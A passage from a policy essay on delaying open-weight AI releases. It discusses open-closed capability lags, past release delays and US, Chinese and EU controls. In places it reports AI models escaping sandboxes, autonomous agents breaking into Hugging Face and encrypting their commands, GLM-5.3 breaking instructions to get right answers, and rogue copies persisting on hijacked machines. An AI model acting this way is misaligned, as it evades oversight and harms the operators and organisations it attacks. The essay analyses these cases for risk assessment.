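For loss of control, the relevant group changes to people who run a capable model without precautions, whether or not they intend harm. They resemble Commey's opportunistic adversaries more than the professional ones. They won't steal weights or train their own model, but they will download whatever is on Hugging Face. A hosted closed model isn't a substitute here, because the provider still monitors it and can shut it down. So careless operators have no substitute until another developer publishes a comparable model, and then they all have one at the same time.

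For this group, λ is the rate at which rivals publish such models. Suppose the next one arrives after four months on average (λ = 3) and a developer delays its own model for six months. The careless operators can expect to go without for

(1 − e^(−3 × 0.5)) / 3 ≈ 0.26 years,

or about three months. Extending the delay to a year would add less than one more month. A six-month delay that every developer observed would last the full six months, so most of the benefit of a long delay depends on the rivals.

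Early access would also have a different purpose, because its recipients would include cloud companies learning to recognise rogue copies of the model. They would be trying to finish before a rival's release. If they needed six months on average, a six-month window would succeed about 37% of the time.

The other change is in the size of the loss. Commey assumes a single number for the irreversible harm of publication, 0.38 for safeguarded open weights at the baseline, and does not estimate how likely or how bad a catastrophe would be. With everything else unchanged, any value above about 0.73 would put permanent controlled access ahead of immediate publication. The baseline harm from opportunistic misuse without safeguards is 0.62 a year, so 0.73 equals only about 14 months of such misuse.

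The main set of simulations never set the expected loss from an uncontrolled AI above 0.65. Safeguarded publication won in 43.6% of combinations, but readers who think the loss is larger than 0.65 can't take comfort from that. There is no reason to change Commey's ranking if the loss is thought to be close to zero.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Nobody has measured how fast each group finds substitutes, so people often cite the lag between open and closed models instead. This lag is the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open model that matches its ability.

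*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking ability. The lag had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI used 70 short tasks and a smaller set of simulated networks. One network requires a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old closed model on the short tasks, but only a model almost seven months old on the networks.

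Other organisations measure different things. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses Epoch AI's hacking index, which combines about fifteen tests, mostly of how well a model builds working exploits (Epoch AI, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*). Epoch AI also has a general index. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring, and Raschka counted the days at each model's release.

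| Measurement | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months |
| Barry, hacking index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, general index | leading open models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, general ability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months |
| CAISI, general ability | GLM-5.2 | about 6 months |
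| Raschka, general index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Raschka, general index | Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

The estimates range from two to eight months, partly because they use different tests. AISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro five months behind on short hacking tasks, while CAISI put the same model eight months behind overall. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap was almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. If that is still true, the shortest lags in the table are probably underestimates.

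A lag of a few months can also mean a big difference in ability when closed models have just improved sharply. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in April 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI and CAISI later tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in Google Chrome's JavaScript engine. CAISI reported a score of 32%, the best for an open model at the time. The leading American models averaged about 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

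Open models quickly narrowed part of that gap. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3, which came out in August, built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on the same benchmark, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Anthropic sells a competing hosted service, but its result suggests a lag of roughly four months on this task.

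### Why the lag is not a group's time to a substitute

In Commey's formula, λ depends on what a particular group can get and use, so a four-month lag between release dates doesn't determine it. Treating that lag as the average time a group needs to find a substitute would make λ equal to 3, and a release would add only 0.05q after a year instead of the baseline 0.39q for sophisticated adversaries.

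The lag is also the wrong measure of a delay's effect when the company already leads the open models. If Moonshot had withheld Kimi K3.1 Pro, careless operators would have had to wait for another open model of the same level, however long ago a closed model had reached it. On Raschka's index, no other open model had matched Kimi K3.1 Pro's score by 3 December 2026, 29 days after Moonshot published the weights. Withholding them would have kept that level of general ability out of open models for at least that long, unless a rival had responded by publishing sooner.

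Groups also differ in what they can do once a model is out. A state agency with stolen weights may be ahead of every public release, and Raschka notes that companies may reach a given score with private models before anyone else sees it. People with ordinary equipment are much further behind. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, from Tom's Hardware, covers Mozilla's estimate of a 4.4-month lag, which is based on hosted versions of the models. In Mozilla's data, the best open model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the best model overall, and the best one that fits on a single graphics chip scores 23 points below. Mozilla campaigns for open models, so it has little reason to exaggerate these gaps.

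A defender may wait less time than the lag, because a company that only needs to check its code can often pay for a hosted closed model today. Companies that must keep their code on their own machines don't have that option, and an average lag doesn't reflect this difference.

Commey's assumption of a constant monthly chance is a problem here too. It implies that a group facing an average wait of four months has a 53% chance of finding a substitute within three. If comparable open models reliably arrived in the fourth month, a three-month delay would hold everyone back for its full length, and extending it beyond the fourth month would achieve nothing. The actual pattern is probably somewhere in between, since developers release models irregularly but seldom take years to release a comparable one.

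The lag depends on the test, and none of these tests measures how likely a model is to escape or keep itself running. Hacking ability is relevant to both, but it's only part of what they require. An open model could be four months behind at finding software flaws and a year behind at keeping itself running on hijacked machines, or the other way round.

### Whether one comparable model makes restriction pointless

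In June 2026, shortly after the release of GLM-5.2, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that freely available models had caught up enough at hacking to make the dispute about access to Anthropic's Mythos irrelevant. At the time, CAISI still considered GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. GLM-5.3's later result on ExploitBench suggests that Uren's claim was premature rather than wrong, at least for that kind of task.

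Commey works out what follows if an adversary already has an adequate substitute. Restricting a new model then takes nothing away from that adversary, but still deprives defenders. Publication with safeguards is better if

**Δb + Δh − Δm > ρ × ΔI,**

where Δb is the yearly gain from wider access, Δh the yearly harm that defenders prevent with the model, Δm the yearly harm from added opportunistic misuse and ΔI the added one-time loss. At the baseline discount rate, a net gain of $100 million a year would outweigh an expected one-time loss of up to about $286 million.

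Most of the argument about loss of control is about ΔI. If careless operators can already download a model that is just as likely to escape and survive, ΔI is close to zero, and even a modest benefit justifies publication.

But two models can have the same score without being substitutes in this sense, mainly because they behave differently. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage hacking scenarios, and it completed three at least once. In separate tests, Irregular forbade the model to output code it had memorised, but it repeatedly did so to reach the right answer. This is much less serious than breaking out of a sandbox. Still, a rival with the same hacking score that followed such instructions would be much less worrying to leave running unattended.

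Cost matters too, because a rogue agent has to earn or steal its computing. AISI estimated that one long attempt on its simulated networks cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at advertised prices, though V4 Pro didn't get as far. A new model with GLM-5.2's ability at V4 Pro's price would let an agent run for almost 40 times as long on the same money. The existence of GLM-5.2 would be a poor reason to treat that model's release as harmless.

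Suppose Heron, the imaginary model from earlier, has an open rival that programs equally well and runs on the same eight chips. Only one in twenty of the rival's fine-tuned variants breaks out of a sandbox, compared with six in twenty of Heron's. A hacker could use either model, so withholding Heron would do little against misuse. But a careless operator would be considerably safer with the rival, so a delay to fix Heron's behaviour could still be worthwhile. If six of the rival's variants had broken out too, and the rival survived as well as Heron in the simulated cloud, holding back Heron alone would protect almost nobody. The developer would do better to use the time helping cloud companies detect both models.

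## Delays and prohibitions so far

No government appears to have stopped a developer from publishing a model's weights. Developers have held back several models voluntarily, for between eleven days and almost nine months. Governments have acquired or proposed powers they could use against a later release. When developers gave a safety reason for a delay, they cited misuse. American, Chinese and European policy documents mention loss of control, but no official seems to have delayed a release because of it.

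### GPT-2, gpt-oss and Kimi K3

| Model | Start of the delay | Full weights | Length | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 14 February 2019 | 5 November 2019 | 264 days | Fake news, spam and impersonation |
| gpt-oss | 11 July 2025 | 5 August 2025 | 25 days | More safety tests |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | promised by 27 July 2026 | 11 days | No public safety reason |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | 25 August 2026 | 11 days | Hacking ability |

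When OpenAI announced GPT-2, it published only the smallest of four versions, which had 124 million parameters. It feared that people would use the full 1.5-billion-parameter model to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate abuse. It released the versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters in May and August 2019, and the full model in November.

During the delay, OpenAI worked with four outside research organisations and built a detector that recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time. Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of news stories the models generated. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the 774-million-parameter version 6.72, so the last release added little to what was already public. OpenAI reported finding no strong evidence that anyone had misused the smaller versions.

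The last 75 days of the delay are harder to defend. In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two researchers at Brown University, published their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2, made with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. After that, OpenAI was withholding its version from people who could download a similar one.

OpenAI planned to release the gpt-oss models in mid-July 2025, but Sam Altman, its chief executive, postponed them for more safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas". (He had also postponed them in June, because of a research result.) On the day it released the weights, OpenAI published a study in which it had fine-tuned gpt-oss as an attacker might, so that work probably accounts for part of the delay. Altman did not give loss of control as a reason for waiting. The tests didn't change OpenAI's decision to publish, but they gave outsiders much better evidence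 about the model than they would otherwise have had.

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Safety was probably not the reason for the gap, or at least not a publicly stated one. When Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 a month later, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay by safety before (reported by Reuters and repeated in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, 2026). Concordia AI has written a risk framework with Z.ai, so Wagner isn't disinterested, but Moonshot could easily have contradicted him. Moonshot may also have had a commercial reason to wait, since a short period as the only host brings in paying customers.

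K3's escape from a test sandbox drew attention in August, after the promised publication date. If Moonshot looked for such behaviour during its eleven days, it either found none or went ahead despite finding it.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3 is the best recent example of a developer holding back weights because of a model's capabilities. The company announced the model on 14 August 2026 and, Axios reported, warned that it was so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would have to delay releasing the weights for two weeks.

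Z.ai had trained the model to find such flaws, but its ability to exploit them rose further than the company had intended. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the score on ExploitBench rose from 24.4% for GLM-5.2 to 54.4% for GLM-5.3. On ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI's agents were taking when they broke into Hugging Face, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks in a six-hour version, against 247 for one of Anthropic's leading models. Z.ai measured the GLM scores itself, but the Anthropic figure comes from elsewhere, according to *GLM-5.3*, a post by the Italian technology company noze.

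The whole improvement came from further training of GLM-5.2, whose weights Z.ai had published in June, so a well-funded group with the right expertise could have tried to make the same improvement. Few groups have Z.ai's training environments, so the delay still kept the finished model from most people. But an ordinary test of GLM-5.2 in June would not have revealed most of what Z.ai achieved with it by August.

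During the delay, selected security partners tested GLM-5.3 in controlled environments. Z.ai added safeguards meant to block malicious requests while still allowing defensive work, and eWeek reports that only vetted partners could use the most sensitive exploit features. The company also launched a public ledger of 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, and offered to scan code for open-source maintainers.

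Accounts differ on when the weights came out. Some give 28 August, two weeks after the announcement. But noze, which checked the model's Hugging Face page on 2 September, gives 25 August. The earlier date is more likely to be right, because 28 August seems to be only the promised deadline.

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the model before and after the delay, or an account of what the security partners found, so it's hard to say what the eleven days achieved. The delay did not remove the model's hacking ability, since Anthropic later got GLM-5.3 to produce complete exploits on ExploitBench. By 2 September people had downloaded the full model 94,403 times and a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, 441,348 times.

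The time was also too short for most defenders. Maintainers who signed up for a scan on the first day would have had a week and a half to receive the results, write fixes and get users to install them. The delay makes more sense as a last round of testing. Two weeks may be enough for that if a bad result would have extended the delay, but Z.ai doesn't appear to have said what result would have done so.

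One control remained after the delay ended: GLM-5.3's licence requires any company that sells access to models and has more than $10 billion in yearly revenue to pass a Z.ai security review before using the model commercially. This could help against a loss of control, since the largest cloud companies are well placed to notice rogue copies. However, Z.ai decides what the review covers, and smaller hosts and people running the model themselves don't need one. GLM-5.3-Flash has an ordinary open-source licence without this requirement.

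Competitors drew different conclusions from the release. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned on 17 August that open models with this level of hacking skill would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the alarm may be exaggerated, because American and British government testers found in July that Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice, the most severe outcome, on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. That finding is fair evidence about K3, but Anthropic's later result makes it a poor guide to GLM-5.3.

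Z.ai's stated reasons concerned hackers, not loss of control. However, the company tried during training to stop the model from exploiting loopholes to earn rewards, which is relevant to control. This seems to have only partly worked, since the security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly broke an instruction in order to reach the right answer.

### American controls on model weights

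The first American government review of open-weight models, published in July 2024 by the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), recommended no immediate restrictions. President Biden had ordered the review in October 2023, and his order's definition of the models in question included ones able to evade human control through deception, so loss of control was within the NTIA's remit. The NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government monitor the marginal risk of open weights and prepare to act if that risk grew. The recommendation was not binding, so it could not have stopped a release.

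Six months later the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule on grounds of national security and foreign policy. Companies would need a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Officials were to presume against granting one except for exports to a short list of allied countries, according to National Law Review.

Open-weight models were exempt, and so were closed models weaker than the best open ones, even if their training exceeded the threshold, as the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains. The exemption for closed models resembled a marginal-risk test, because controlling a closed model achieves little when people can download a better one. Oddly, the exemptions also meant that each stronger open release would free more closed models from control, and that a developer who didn't want to apply for a licence could publish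 the weights instead.

The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's auditors, found a year later that the rule was still legally in effect. Many accounts describe it as rescinded, but Commerce had only announced that it planned to rescind it. National Law Review notes that officials could start enforcing it again without notice. Even then, the rule would not restrict the release of open weights, because its text still exempts them.

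### The June 2026 directive

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting the models or letting any foreign person use them, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

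The government cited national security but gave no details in its letter, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The company reviewed a demonstration and found that the technique exposed a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions another, single-source report that officials were worried about a China-linked group gaining access to Mythos and copying its abilities. Anthropic says nobody raised this with the company. Both explanations concern people misusing or copying the models, not a model escaping control.

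A further letter on 26 June exempted certain trusted partners. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says access to both models resumed the next day. National Law Review reports that Fable returned with extra safeguards and Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions.

If Anthropic's account of the flaws is right, the directive took two models away from their users for 19 days and averted almost no harm. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, and the government has not published its evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants a law that sets out a fair and transparent process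 for doing so.

The directive worked only because the models were hosted. It would have come too late if Anthropic had published the weights at launch, a few days earlier.

### How publication avoids export control

American export rules cover identifiable things that one party transfers to another. Hoefer notes that a hosted model fits these rules poorly, because users receive its answers but never the model itself. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts for a similar reason that letting a foreigner use a hosted model counts as an export, and at least one company has sued over the question. The weights fit the rules much better because they are a file. The Harvard essay accepts that giving someone access to them is probably a release of technology, so a developer may need a licence to send unpublished weights to a laboratory abroad.

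Under Section 734.7, the export regulations don't apply to published software and technology, and posting something on a public website counts as publishing it. This exclusion is meant to protect free access to information. It has a strange result for open weights, since a company might need permission to give its model to one foreign partner but not to publish it for everyone.

Officials could try to act before a developer posts the weights, while export rules still apply to them. A letter like Lutnick's could then require a licence to export the weights. It is unclear, and apparently untested, whether such a letter could also forbid posting them, and a developer would raise constitutional objections. Commerce could instead write an exception into section 734.7, as it has for some encryption software and for computer files that are ready to produce a gun on a machine. No such exception exists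 for model weights, but adding one for certain weights would be the clearest American route to stopping a publication in advance.

After a model is published, export law can still affect access to what people need to run or improve it. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can work at the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious candidate. In January 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to consider exports of some advanced Nvidia chips to China case by case, under nine conditions. One involves cloud companies promising not to transfer weights trained on those chips. Such a promise can bind a developer before it publishes anything. But it depends on which chips the developer used, so it would cover a harmless translation model as well as a dangerous agent.

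### Proposed American bans on Chinese models

The strongest open models mostly come from China, where American officials can't stop a release. In the summer of 2026 they discussed what they could do inside the United States. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that the White House preferred to ban specific Chinese models on national-security grounds. Tech Policy Press reports that officials suggested they would restrict Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's answers. Restrictions imposed for that reason would be closer to a trade dispute than to a safety measure. Lawfare reports that by early September the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had said sanctions were "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations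 signed a letter against broad restrictions. OpenAI signed too, although the Times reported that it was privately lobbying for limits on Chinese models.

A ban on named models could at least be selective. It might stop American cloud companies from hosting a model they would otherwise offer to thousands of customers, including careless ones. But it would not apply to operators in other countries, and it would come after publication, when anyone could already have downloaded a copy. A ban in one country therefore gives limited protection against a rogue agent that spreads between countries.

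### China's draft export catalogue

China is better placed to act before publication because the developers are under its jurisdiction. According to Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, Reuters reported in July 2026 that the Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models. The same article argues that Beijing already had the legal power to limit open releases but had chosen not to use it.

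On 16 October the ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Developers would need a licence to export the weights and other core technology of a model that meets any one of three tests:

- training that used at least 10²⁶ operations
- at least two trillion parameters
- a place in the global top ten for certain abilities

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* describes the parameter test as applying to models trained on "important data", a legal category of sensitive information. *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), by the American law firm Akin, treats models trained on such data as a separate item, so on that reading a model could need a licence for its size alone.

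No Chinese model released by 20 October reached the computing threshold, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The largest training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. Four models had more than two trillion parameters, including Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. GLM-5.3, the only model that a Chinese developer had held back as dangerous by that date, has 753 billion parameters, so the size tests would have missed it. A separate item on AI that finds software vulnerabilities might have covered it.

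The ranking test is much broader. It refers to leading evaluations without naming them, and it counts popularity, training efficiency and safety as well as ability, so a model could need a licence because it is unusually safe. ChinaTalk considers the controls on frontier models mainly a way to protect intellectual property, which would explain why they don't depend more closely on how dangerous a model is.

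The treatment of open models matters more than the thresholds. The proposal would exempt technology that is already public, including open-source releases, which gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rule takes effect. The ministry promises automatic licences for new open-source work, and Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that developers could export it as soon as they register it. Officials would then know about a release in advance but normally couldn't refuse it. Alex Colville, an analyst of Chinese AI, told the South China Morning Post that it was unclear what the expedited process would mean in practice (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). Officials could presumably slow the registrations down. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, takes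 the proposal as a sign that Beijing wants to show it can stop the outflow of models, even though it isn't doing so now.

Preventing loss of control is one of the stated aims. A ministry spokesperson said the controls would prevent misuse and "ensure that AI remains under human control", but the spokesperson's examples, malicious code and attacks on sensitive systems, were both misuse. The items that come closest to addressing loss of control concern AI agents. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a note by a Beijing law firm, explains that the criteria for these items include an agent's ability to plan, work with other agents and operate tools and systems. Those abilities would help a model escape, but the draft doesn't appear to include a criterion for whether a model has ever tried to.

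The consultation closed on 15 November, and no final catalogue seems to have followed by early December. In *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), posted on 1 December, the South Korean law firm Yulchon still expected the ministry to settle the scope. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted two days later, also described a draft. Either firm may have written its text some weeks before posting it.

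One part of the announcement took effect immediately. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register before they transfer ownership of any listed technology abroad or license it for use there. It is uncertain whether this covers posting weights on a public website. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form includes a question about exports without a contract, which may refer to open-source releases. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, so the requirement has not halted open releases.

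### The European Union's power to restrict a model

The EU's AI Act partly exempts open models. A developer that publishes a model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence does not have to prepare the technical documentation that other developers of general-purpose models must provide to regulators and business customers. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

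The exemption ends if the model poses "systemic risk". The EU presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, though the developer can try to rebut it. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model, using criteria that include its abilities and autonomy. Developers of any model with systemic risk must test it, reduce its systemic risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents, whether the weights are open or closed.

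The EU's rules address loss of control much more directly than the American and Chinese measures do. The AI Act's preamble mentions unintended problems of control and models that copy themselves. The Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, lists loss of control as one of four risks that signatories must assess. Signatories also promise to put a model on the market only if they judge its risks acceptable, and to send the Commission's AI Office a safety report beforehand. Amazon and Mistral signed in 2025. Meta refused, and the major Chinese developers weren't on the original list of signatories.

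Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand access to a model to evaluate it, for instance after a warning from its scientific panel. If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern", the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk and, where necessary, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

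Recalling a model does little once other people hold its weights. The Act doesn't require the Commission's approval before publication, and the Commission normally deals with models that are already on the market. It might restrict a model before its weights are released if the developer first offered it as a hosted service in Europe, as Moonshot and Z.ai have done, because the hosted launch would put the model on the market. If the weights followed eleven days later, the Commission would have very little time to evaluate the model.

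The computing threshold also misses some capable models. GLM-5.3 uses 40 billion parameters for each token, so by the usual estimate Z.ai would have needed about 42 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁵ operations. The threshold also covers large models that have never shown a tendency to escape.

### Could any of these powers stop Heron?

Heron, the imaginary model from earlier, has 900 billion parameters and took 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Suppose its developer has the strong evidence of escape and survival but still intends to publish the weights next week.

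| Instrument | Could it stop the publication? | Would it cover Heron? |
|---|---|---|
| US rule of January 2025 | No, published weights are exempt | No |
| US letter to a named company | Perhaps, but this is untested | Yes, if officials choose to name it |
| US ban on a Chinese model | No, it limits only use in the United States | Yes, if officials choose to name it |
| China's draft catalogue | Probably not, if licences are automatic | Only through a top-ten ranking or an item on agents |
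| EU AI Act | Only if the Commission acts before the weights are out | Only if the Commission designates it |

An American letter would be the fastest of these, and it could be limited to one model. Lutnick's letter took effect the evening it arrived. But the procedure would not require officials to show that Heron was dangerous, and they could send the same letter about the harmless version. The Commission would have to evaluate Heron and discuss the findings with its developer, so it is more likely to tell the two versions apart but unlikely to finish within a week.

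## Costs to research, security work and ordinary users

If Heron's developer or a government withheld the model's weights, the cost would fall on people who wanted them for harmless work. This cost is *C* in the break-even rule, and the values used for it so far have been invented. Nobody has measured all of it, but decent evidence about parts of it suggests that *C* depends heavily on whether people can make do with an older open model.

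### Research that needs the weights

Much safety research needs only a model's answers, which a hosted service provides. But researchers need the weights to examine a model's internal computations, to train it further without a provider's permission, or to keep one exact version for later.

As a model reads text, each of its layers produces a long list of intermediate numbers, called activations. In 2025 Nguyen and colleagues recorded the activations of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B while it read prompts from tests and prompts from ordinary use. They then fitted a linear probe, a formula that multiplies each activation by a coefficient and adds up the results:

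w · a + b

Here *a* is the list of activations, and the researchers choose *w* and *b* so that the total tends to be positive for tests and negative for ordinary use. The probes could distinguish the two, so the model had some internal representation of the difference. Testers can therefore use probes to look for test awareness that never appears in a model's written reasoning, though this result doesn't prove that the model acts on the difference.

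Soligo, Turner and colleagues, also in 2025, went further and edited the activations. They fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B until it gave hostile answers on many subjects, as in the *Emergent Misalignment* experiments. They found the direction *v* in which its activations differed between hostile and ordinary answers, and removed that component while the model was running:

a′ = a − (a · v)v

(with *v* scaled to length 1). This largely suppressed the hostile answers, even in versions they had fine-tuned on different data. Such work is impossible through an ordinary API because, as Tse and colleagues point out, it doesn't give access to a model's parameters or internal patterns.

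Both studies used models that were already more than six months old, so delaying those models' release by a few weeks would hardly have affected them. Other research needs newer models. When DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, the interpretability company Goodfire could look for the internal features behind its long chains of reasoning, including those involved when it abandons one approach and tries another. No open model from a year earlier reasoned at such length, so none would have been useful for this work. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* gives R1 as its example of a release that let outsiders do safety research close to the frontier.

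Research on loss of control will often resemble the R1 case. Someone investigating why Kimi K3 left its sandbox has to study K3, or at least a model that does the same thing. A fix that works on Qwen2.5 may fail on a model that can plan for two days.

Researchers without access to a model's weights can still use hosted fine-tuning services to test, in part, how its safeguards fail under further training. But the provider decides which training data to accept, and a researcher trying to strip out safeguards looks much like an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training their own models of about 7 billion parameters. They filtered text about dangerous biology out of the training data, then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge. The filtering used less than 1% of the training compute and made the models much more resistant to learning that knowledge, though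 it also removed many harmless documents. This study of misuse did not require anyone to release a frontier model. However, few researchers outside the big companies could afford to test in the same way whether the result holds for a model a hundred times larger.

Hosted models also change. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, then went back to an earlier version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. After that, anyone who wanted to study the faulty version needed OpenAI's help. Some changes are hard to notice. Fortune (2026) covered a backlash in June 2026 over silent downgrades in Anthropic's Fable 5, although Anthropic said its restrictions did not affect the vast majority of coding and machine-learning work. According to Lawfare, Fable also passed questions about cybersecurity, chemistry, biology and distillation to a weaker model,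 Opus 4.8. A researcher who didn't know this could easily attribute Opus's answers to Fable.

A downloaded model does not change unless someone edits it, so researchers can repeat each other's experiments on the same model. They can publish the file's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single number in the file, so that others can check they are testing the same model.

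### Hugging Face's investigation

Hugging Face noticed the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents through an automated system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. To work out what the intruders had done, its staff first sent the attack logs to leading commercial models through their APIs, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The logs were full of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. The security newsletter tl;dr sec identifies the models that refused as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

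The team switched to GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own machines, and used it to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. From these the team reconstructed the order of the attack, listed the credentials the agents had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes a later, fuller timeline that covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The agents had split up and encrypted many of their commands, and GLM-5.2 helped decipher most of them. Because the model ran locally, the analysis did not send the stolen credentials outside the company's systems.

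Some of the coverage gave GLM-5.2 too much credit. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, wrote that the company used it both to detect the attack and to understand it. In its own disclosure, Hugging Face doesn't name the model that detected the attack, and credits GLM-5.2 only with analyzing the logs. The investigators' own account is good evidence that an open model sped up their work, but there is no evidence that the model stopped the intruders.

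The case is also good evidence that safeguards on hosted models can get in the way of real defensive work. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, an independent commentary, likewise advises responders not to assume their tools will accept genuine attack material. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, went further, arguing that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that open models let his staff work "without asking anyone's permission", but his business depends on such models. His company's disclosure is more careful, and says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

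The case can't show that withholding a newer model would have done any harm. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in mid-June, about four weeks before the investigation. Hugging Face would still have had it in time after a two-week delay, but a six-week delay would have forced the team to use an older open model. Hugging Face hasn't reported whether an older model could have done the work. Reading logs and undoing simple encryption is easier than planning an intrusion, so an older model might well have been good enough, even if slower or less accurate. Withholding GLM-5.3, which came out in August, would not have affected the July investigation.

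The case supports, at most, the conclusion that defenders need some capable model they can run themselves. Hugging Face recommends having one ready before an attack. A reader commenting on the disclosure asked whether a 27-billion-parameter model would be enough for organisations without an expensive server. Hugging Face's logs could help answer that question.

### People who need a model of their own

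Hospitals, law firms and banks may have records that they cannot send to an outside company. If they have the money for servers, they are the users who lose most when a developer withholds a frontier model, because they could have run it. At the rent of $3 per chip per hour assumed earlier, the four data-centre chips that the compressed version of Ergo needs would cost about $105,000 a year:

4 × $3 × 24 × 365 ≈ $105,000

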